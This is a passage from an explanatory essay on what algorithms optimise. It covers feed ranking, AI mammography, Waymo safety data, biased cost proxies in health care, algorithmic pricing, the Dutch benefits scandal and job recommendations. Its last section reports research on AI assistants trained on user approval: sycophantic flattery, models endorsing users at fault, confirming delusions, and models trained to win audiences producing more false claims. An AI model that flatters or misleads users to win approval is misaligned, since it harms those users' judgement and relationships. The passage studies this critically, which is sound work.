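Even a perfect deactivation trial tests a whole service, not just its ranking algorithm. Someone who leaves Instagram also loses her friends' photos, strangers' comments and the adverts. The trial with Meta left WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger available, so people could still send private messages.

The result also depends on what people do instead. Those who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other phone apps, including TikTok and YouTube, which also use ranking algorithms. The 0.041 SD effect therefore measures the difference between Instagram and a mixture of its rivals, and would not include any harm that Instagram and those rivals do equally.

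The effect of leaving can be split into two steps:

Effect of leaving = effect of switching to a chronological feed + effect of then leaving altogether

The deactivation trials measure only the total effect of leaving the service. If that effect is 0.060 SD, the ranking could account for all of it or none. The ranking could even be making people happier, in which case the rest of the service would be doing more harm than the total suggests.

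Some evidence shows that a social network can do harm without a ranked feed. When Facebook spread from one American college to the next in 2004 and 2005, students' mental health got worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, according to a study that Allcott and colleagues cite. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a ranked feed can't have been the cause. Students could still look through one another's profiles and compare lives. The finding doesn't rule out harm from today's feeds, which work very differently.

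The Dutch results suggest the opposite, since the apps associated with feeling worse were the ones that rely most on recommendations. The researchers list recommendation algorithms among the possible reasons, along with the idealised images on those apps and the time the apps take from better activities. Ranking can worsen both of these other problems, by promoting the most flattering photos or finding the next video more quickly, so the explanations are hard to separate even in principle.

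The cleanest test is to change only the ranking. Gauthier's seven-week experiment on X did this and found no significant effect on well-being in either direction. Its participants were adults on a platform built mostly around text and news, so it is weak evidence about 14-year-olds on TikTok.

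## Efficiency in health care, driving, pricing and public services

Hospitals, landlords and tax offices usually adopt machine learning for **efficiency**, which means more output per unit of input, such as more patients seen per doctor or more rent per flat. Whether a system counts as efficient depends on which output is measured. When the gain is real, it may go to the owner, the customers or the taxpayer.

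An efficient system is more likely to help people when its objective is close to the outcome they want. A program that looks for tumours has an objective close to what patients want, but one that sets rents to maximise a landlord's income may achieve its objective by making tenants pay more.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether software could make many second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support.

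In the AI group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so a radiologist still looked at every image.

The first four rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last row is calculated from them by division.

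| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 readings | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, while the false-alarm rate barely changed. If efficiency means cancers found per reading, it more than doubled.

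But screening can also find tumours that would never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. A program could find more cancers without saving any lives. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Fewer interval cancers would suggest that the extra detections had caught dangerous tumours in time.

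*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI wasn't more than 20% worse, and the result just meets that test but doesn't show that AI was better. The press release that ecancer published nevertheless says AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, while an expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the difference non-significant.

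Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose significantly with AI, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of the increase came from 76 additional cancers found at screening. The published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity with AI was 338 out of 420. The increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because finding a harmless tumour at screening raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one.

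It is somewhat reassuring that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and that the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer did not increase. Some of the rest may be slow tumours that a later screening would have found, in which case finding them early could still help. Establishing how many women benefited would require longer follow-up and, ideally, a count of deaths.

Who benefits from the saved readings may depend on how hospitals use the time. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who wasn't involved in the trial, told Science Media Centre Spain (*A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026) that fewer readings would free time for complex cases when experienced radiologists are scarce. A hospital could instead employ fewer radiologists, which would benefit whoever pays for the service. The trial didn't assess cost-effectiveness. It tested one program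 in one country, and there is no second reading to save in countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States.

Screening programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI. The German study included 463,094 women, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000. Neither programme assigned women at random, so MASAI remains the better evidence. The Swedish government and cancer charities funded MASAI, not the software's manufacturer.

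### Driverless cars and the people they are compared with

Avoiding crashes is also close to what passengers and pedestrians want. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the most data. The latest peer-reviewed study comparing its injury crashes with those of human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

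These researchers work for Waymo, which has since applied similar methods to more recent data. Its *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and lists 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, which amounts to about 840 fewer injury crashes over that distance.

Waymo's crashes are fairly easy to count because federal rules require the company to report even minor ones. Human drivers' crashes are harder to count because people often don't call the police. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human rate to account for them. This correction makes Waymo's advantage look larger, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

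Location matters more, because the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The comparison therefore has to match where the cars drive. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and leaves out motorways, but this requires a model of how risk varies within a city. The company says no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body funded by American car insurers, published an outside check of Waymo's safety. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that people would normally report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026). The study covered about 50 million driverless miles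 from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small (Benzinga, 2026).

Waymo's measured safety benefit in San Francisco depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Its 90% reduction in injury crashes there is its largest in any city, but IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, half the reduction it found in Los Angeles. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low figure. IIHS also had to judge from written descriptions which of Waymo's crashes a person would have reported, which is harder for minor damage than for a serious injury.

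*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, without using mileage. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash less, but the findings are consistent with Waymo's, because a type of crash that has fallen more than the rest should also make up a smaller share of the total.

People also dispute which human drivers belong in the comparison. Averages for human drivers include people who are drunk or half asleep, and many who drive old cars. Insurance claims help correct for the old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with safety aids, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). For passengers who would otherwise have taken an Uber, the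 relevant comparison is with sober professional drivers. Those who would otherwise have taken the bus may have been safer on it, since Streetsblog cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for anyone to say much about how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, so human drivers covering Waymo's total distance would be expected to cause only three or four deaths, and a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

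The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile is still strong, partly because studies using different baselines find a reduction. It is less clear whether the cars make a city more efficient. They need no driver, which saves the company wages and may eventually put drivers out of work. Streetsblog reports that they spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars, which adds to traffic. Crash rates also leave out cases where a car blocks an ambulance without touching it.

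### When medical cost stood in for medical need

In the 2010s, many American hospitals used software to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments. This help was meant for people with the greatest medical needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, because insurers record costs reliably and sick people usually need more expensive care.

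In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined one widely used program. They used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The program didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

Patients with equal costs were not always equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had more difficulty getting it. Suppose a white patient has four conditions and receives $2,500 of care for each, while a Black patient has five and receives $2,000 of care for each. Care for each patient costs $10,000, so an accurate cost prediction gives them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.

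The hospital automatically considered patients for the extra help if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Some white patients therefore got places ahead of sicker Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data but changed the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7%. (The paper's more famous figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a different calculation, which replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.)

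The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost is a reasonable objective for a hospital that only wants to save money, since it has good reason to find its most expensive patients. It is a bad proxy when the purpose is to help the sickest. Illness raises spending, but so does being able to see a doctor, which makes this a causal version of the proxy problem described earlier.

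After the study, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, to show that the program wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools. The 2019 results describe an old program, so they don't show how today's hospital software performs. The most reusable part of the study is its test, which compares how ill people with the same score are.

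### Pricing software at petrol stations

Pricing software can be very efficient for its owner because it optimises profit, which is the outcome the owner wants. Customers may gain too if the software cuts prices to fill empty hotel rooms, but it may also learn to stop competing on price.

A petrol station that cuts its price can win a day's extra customers if a rival on the same road doesn't match the cut until the next day. If the rival uses software that matches it within minutes, the first station gains almost nothing and has little reason to cut again. Both can then charge more without agreeing to do so. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to tackle under competition law, which generally prohibits agreements rather than high prices.

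Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues looked for this in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In the 2020 version, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted it but didn't change when only one did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the software took time to learn.

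The researchers couldn't see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. A new manager or a renovation could cause similar changes, so they also relied on brand-wide adoption, which an individual station doesn't control. The contrast between one adopter and two is harder to explain by better management alone.

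If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a hypothetical figure, a 28% increase in that margin would cost a driver about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank. Most of that money is transferred from the driver to the station, so a utilitarian who counts every euro equally would see little change in total welfare, apart from any journeys that people no longer make. A prioritarian would want to know whether the drivers are poorer than the stations' shareholders.

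### RealPage and American rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords supplied data on their leases, and the software used data from competing landlords to make its recommendations. Much of the information it used was private, unlike German petrol prices, which stations must publish.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using pricing software raised rents more than others in booms but cut them more in slumps, as one would want from efficient pricing. They also found signs of coordination between landlords, worth an average of about $25 a month for each affected flat. Both findings can be true, and a landlord who reported only how quickly the software responds to the market would leave out this cost to tenants.

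In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that it helped landlords avoid competing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company agreed to stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and to train its models on private data only if it is at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from cutting rents, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no penalty to the government and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate case brought by tenants, landlords agreed to pay more than $141 million.

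The settlement doesn't establish how much the software raised rents, but it shows that the government thought the main problem was the sharing of private data and the rules that landlords and RealPage had built around it. Removing those may do little about the German problem, because each station can watch its rivals' public prices and doesn't need to share data.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

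The algorithm in the Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, mentioned earlier, is often blamed for ruining families, and it did contribute. From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for questioning the score.

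No one lost money because of a high score alone. The severity came mainly from how the tax office and the courts applied the law. If a family received €10,000 in benefit and couldn't prove that it had paid €200 of its own share of the childcare bill, the tax office could demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

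Officials also made choices that didn't depend on the model. Investigators suspected certain childminding agencies of fraud and stopped payments to all the parents who used them, including many who had done nothing wrong. They decided on very weak grounds that some parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied those parents a normal repayment plan. Parents who appealed could wait years, and officials sometimes withheld documents that would have helped them.

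The tax office would still have ruined some of these families if it had removed only the model. A false alarm from the model would have done much less harm if the office had demanded only €200. But the model helped decide who faced the harsh rules, and it made non-Dutch applicants more likely to be among them. There is no reliable estimate of how many families would have escaped without it.

A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. The state promised victims at least €30,000 each. The policy would once have looked efficient if judged by money recovered per inspector, because that measure excluded the families' losses.

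### Choosing a better objective for job recommendations

Public services can also try to correct an objective before it does damage. France's public employment service recommends vacancies to job seekers, and it could rank them by how well they match what a person asked for or by her chance of getting the job. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked with the service to compare these rankings with combinations of the two, in experiments run in March 2022 and June 2023.

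The two rankings are very different. On average, the vacancy a job seeker was most likely to get ranked 2,027th by her preferences, and the vacancy that best matched her preferences ranked 4,403rd by her chance of being hired.

In the researchers' model, a job seeker applies when a vacancy seems worth the effort and the risk of rejection. The value of showing her a vacancy is the chance she applies, multiplied by her chance of getting the job if she does, multiplied by how much better off the job would make her. Nobody can observe the last part directly. But a job that she is very likely to apply for is probably worth more to her, so the model infers it from *a*, the chance that she applies. If *p* is her chance of being hired once she has applied, then:

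Score = p × −log(1 − a)

The table uses invented chances for three vacancies and multiplies the scores by 1,000 to make them easier to read.

| Vacancy | Chance she applies (a) | Chance of success if she applies (p) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 30% | 1% | 3.6 |
| Decent job | 10% | 6% | 6.3 |
| Unappealing job | 1% | 20% | 2.0 |

A system that ranks jobs by predicted applications would put the dream job first, and one that ranks them only by success rate would put the unappealing job first. The decent job has the highest expected benefit. The difficulty with revealed preference arises again here, even if the user is neither impulsive nor mistaken. Her application shows that a job is worth trying for, but not how much she can expect to gain.

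In the first experiment, 18,947 participants each received ten recommendations from one of five rankings. People clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies recommended by the preference-based ranking and applied for 0.45%. The most successful combination selected the half of the vacancies with the best hiring prospects and then sorted them by preference. It got the highest ratings and about 15% more clicks than the preference-based ranking.

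For the second experiment, with 30,973 participants, the team built a system that still predicted hires but also considered preferences and likely applications. People who received its recommendations applied for about twice as many of the recommended jobs as people who received the preference-based list. A system that predicted only applications did about as well on this measure, as expected.

More applications aren't necessarily an improvement, since each takes effort and most fail. Hires would be more informative, but there were too few to compare properly, with only three in the first experiment. In the second, one combined ranking led to about three times as many hires as the preference-based list, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level and was one of several comparisons.

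The researchers therefore used their model to estimate welfare. The system that combined hiring, preferences and applications came close to the best possible ranking, and the one that predicted applications was only slightly worse. The researchers say this simple proxy worked fairly well because people rarely apply for any given vacancy, but warn that the gap could be much larger if recommendations had more influence on what people apply for.

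These welfare gains depend on the model being right about how people search for work, including its assumption that job seekers know their chances of success. The "preference" ranking also only partly reflected the job seeker's own view. She stated the wage and hours she wanted, but the employment service decided how much each factor counted, giving two-thirds of the weight to occupation and skills and less than 7% to the wage.

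The experiments also had no group without recommendations, so they show which list people responded to best but not whether any list helped them find work. If the service used the best ranking for everyone, it might recommend the same vacancy to hundreds of people and reduce each one's chance of getting it. Bied and colleagues suggest limiting how often the system recommends each vacancy, though some job seekers would then see a slightly worse list so that others have a better chance.

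## AI assistants trained on user approval

France's employment service could count job applications and hires, but no single result shows whether a chat assistant's answers helped, because people ask for things as different as recipes, computer code and marriage advice. Developers therefore train assistants partly on what people think of the answers. People will notice a bad recipe when they cook it, but they may never find out that the advice they got about their marriage was bad.

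### From ratings to training

An assistant begins as a language model trained to predict text. OpenAI describes the next steps in its training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then gives the model a prompt, scores its answers with several **reward signals**, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules, and whether users like it.

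People can't rate every answer during training, so developers often build a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Most of the data used to train these models records short-term preferences, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude.

As with X's feed, the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding over an old argument. In the invented scores below, the total is the main score plus the approval score times its weight.

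| Answer | Main score | Approval score | Total, approval weight 0.5 | Total, approval weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You may have hurt your sister" | 8 | 6 | 11 | 20 |
| "You did what was right for you" | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 24 |

The higher weight makes training favour the second answer, so the model becomes more likely to reassure other people too. The woman rates the answer before phoning her sister. She may also enjoy hearing that she was right, whether or not she was.

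### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was noticeably more prone to **sycophancy** (excessive flattery or agreement). According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

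The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the problem came from the button feedback.

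Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its metrics are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes are sensible because the user trial, like the new reward signal, recorded whether people liked the answers and so could miss sycophancy.

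OpenAI noticed the problem within days, probably because the flattery was so obvious. A milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people soon regret. It would help less if the assistant permanently convinced the woman who skipped the wedding that she was right. Carroll and colleagues found the same difficulty with judging any system by people's later preferences.

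### How often assistants take the user's side

A single bad update doesn't show how common the problem is. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on three sets of personal questions and statements. One set came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer.

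| Material | People who endorsed the user's conduct | Average for the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Forum posts whose writers readers had blamed | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | No figure given | 47% |

The paper says that models endorsed users' conduct "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart for general advice shows each model's difference from the human figure of 39%, and the paper gives the average difference as 48%. The 87% in the table is the sum of these two figures, so it depends on the same interpretation. For general advice and harmful acts, the researchers counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which left a median of 885 answers per model to the 3,027 general advice questions.

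The forum test included only people whom readers had blamed, so it measures how often a model excuses somebody at fault but not how often it blames somebody innocent. A model that blamed everyone would have got a perfect score. Still, excusing half the people whom readers had blamed is a poor result for anyone who wanted an outside opinion.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, according to their 2025 preprint, on models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Companies have released many models since then, so the percentages may not apply to the assistants people use now.

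### Flattery in the middle of a quarrel

The same team ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own past with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to repair the conflict by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour was half a point lower, a drop of about 10%. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the assistant 8–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

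The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Participants trusted the answer more when told that a human had written it, but this didn't significantly change its effect on their judgement.

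These experiments measured whether people intended to reconcile, not whether they did. Apologising is also not always right, and a woman who always takes the blame for her partner's temper might be better off with some support. This objection applies less to the imagined disputes, because forum readers had judged the person to be at fault, but nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts.

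Cheng and colleagues also compared an approving assistant with a disapproving one but didn't include a neutral one. Part of the difference could therefore come from the disapproving assistant making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

A follow-up study with two of the same authors added the missing comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the results may overstate the effect of flattery in everyday use.

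People with the flattering assistant felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. After three weeks, though, the three assistants did not differ in their effect on general mood. People with the flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with real social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral assistant, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent about as much time with other people as before.

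Ibrahim and colleagues think people were comparing their friends with the assistant. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the assistant. In the flattering group, the gap was only 0.13 points. Friends may have seemed like worse listeners beside an assistant that always agreed, even though they hadn't changed. This is a small effect on one of many measures, and it may fade or grow with longer use.

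The team also tested whether flattery turns people against the person they are arguing with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering assistant didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than one with a neutral assistant. This doesn't contradict the result from Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions, but it strengthens the suspicion that the disapproving assistant caused some of the original effect.

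### Why developers get a poor signal

In a final experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and pick one to continue with. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third or so expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

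Suppose a developer tests the two assistants from Cheng's experiment on real users. The flattering one gets better ratings, and more people say they'll come back, so the developer releases it. The test doesn't record the apologies that users didn't make. A friend who never got one isn't part of the test, since she may not even use the assistant, so the harm to her is an externality.

Ratings are still useful for many questions. A programmer whose code doesn't run will press thumbs-down, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings are a worse guide when the user can't check the answer or wants to hear a particular one, and both are usually true of advice about a quarrel.

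Letting people choose a style wouldn't solve this, because many would choose flattery, but it would help the minority who want their views challenged. People who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

Experiments can show how flattery affects volunteers, but not how often serious cases arise in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases in which the assistant might lead people to believe falsehoods, or to judge or act in ways that don't reflect their own values.

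One of Anthropic's models filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
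| Moral judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |

The first rate is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that this would mean 76,000 such conversations a day for an assistant that has 100 million. Moderate cases are more common, and their frequency varies by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one scale, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

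These ratings describe the risk of harm, not proven harm. Someone who asks Claude to write a message to his girlfriend might send words he doesn't mean, or the draft might help him say something he had struggled to express. The researchers therefore looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had drafted. They found evidence of harmful actions in 0.018% of conversations and of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot.

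The classifier could also have overcounted severe cases. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would pass that test. Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would raise about 750 false alarms in 1.5 million conversations, compared with the roughly 1,140 it rated severe for distorted beliefs. The study is therefore better evidence of where problems concentrate than of exactly how many there are.

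Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate and severe cases got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words and showed signs of regret, but still above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. A company that relied on these ratings would therefore get complaints from users who regretted sending a text message, but approval from users who had come to believe in a conspiracy.

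Such cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. The models changed during that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started rating conversations.

Raw approval differs from what a company trains on, so the team also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each and let the preference model choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from had little effect on how often it chose a bad one. The preference model was better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it didn't reliably steer Claude away from bad answers.

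### Chatbots and loneliness

People also use assistants for company, where one might expect approval and benefit to go together. Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). The 981 adults in the study agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

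On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, even after accounting for how lonely they were at the start. They also saw less of other people and depended more on ChatGPT emotionally. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have used ChatGPT more because they were lonely.

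The evidence about the voices is better because people were randomly assigned to use them or to type. For a given amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. This comparison is still somewhat imperfect because it is between people who used the chatbot for equal lengths of time, and the voices led people to use it for longer, about six minutes a day instead of four. Someone who types for six minutes may be keener, or lonelier, than someone who talks for six. The apparent advantage also shrank or disappeared among heavier users.

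In the trial, people who had longer conversations with ChatGPT were generally doing worse, which gives developers a reason not to treat longer conversations as a success. The trial doesn't show that ChatGPT causes or cures loneliness.

### Winning over a simulated audience

Companies also use language models to write for customers and voters, who can reward a message without checking it. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one variant of the method, on the audience's reasons too.

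The table gives the results for that version. A model that had not improved would win 50% of contests against its untrained version. Another AI model judged which messages contained false claims, and human raters checked that model's accuracy.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
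| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, reflects Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% on social media. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter. The paper also mixes the two models in some of its other headline figures, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation.

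The sales results also suggest that Llama didn't succeed mainly by lying. It won about six more contests in every 100 but made false claims in only about 0.3 more pitches per 100. A company might therefore be able to remove the false pitches and keep most of the gain. It might not choose to, since much of the harm from false claims would fall on its customers.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests a simulated audience can predict what shoppers like. It doesn't show how real voters would respond to disinformation, or whether real competition, in which regulators and rivals can expose a false claim, would push models as far.

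### Evidence that assistants help

Some experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people who chatted with a bot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session and, on most days, ended up less lonely than a comparison group. Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, so the chatbot can't account for the whole decline. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, and people who disliked the chatbot may have dropped out. Even so, the daily relief seems real, and participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

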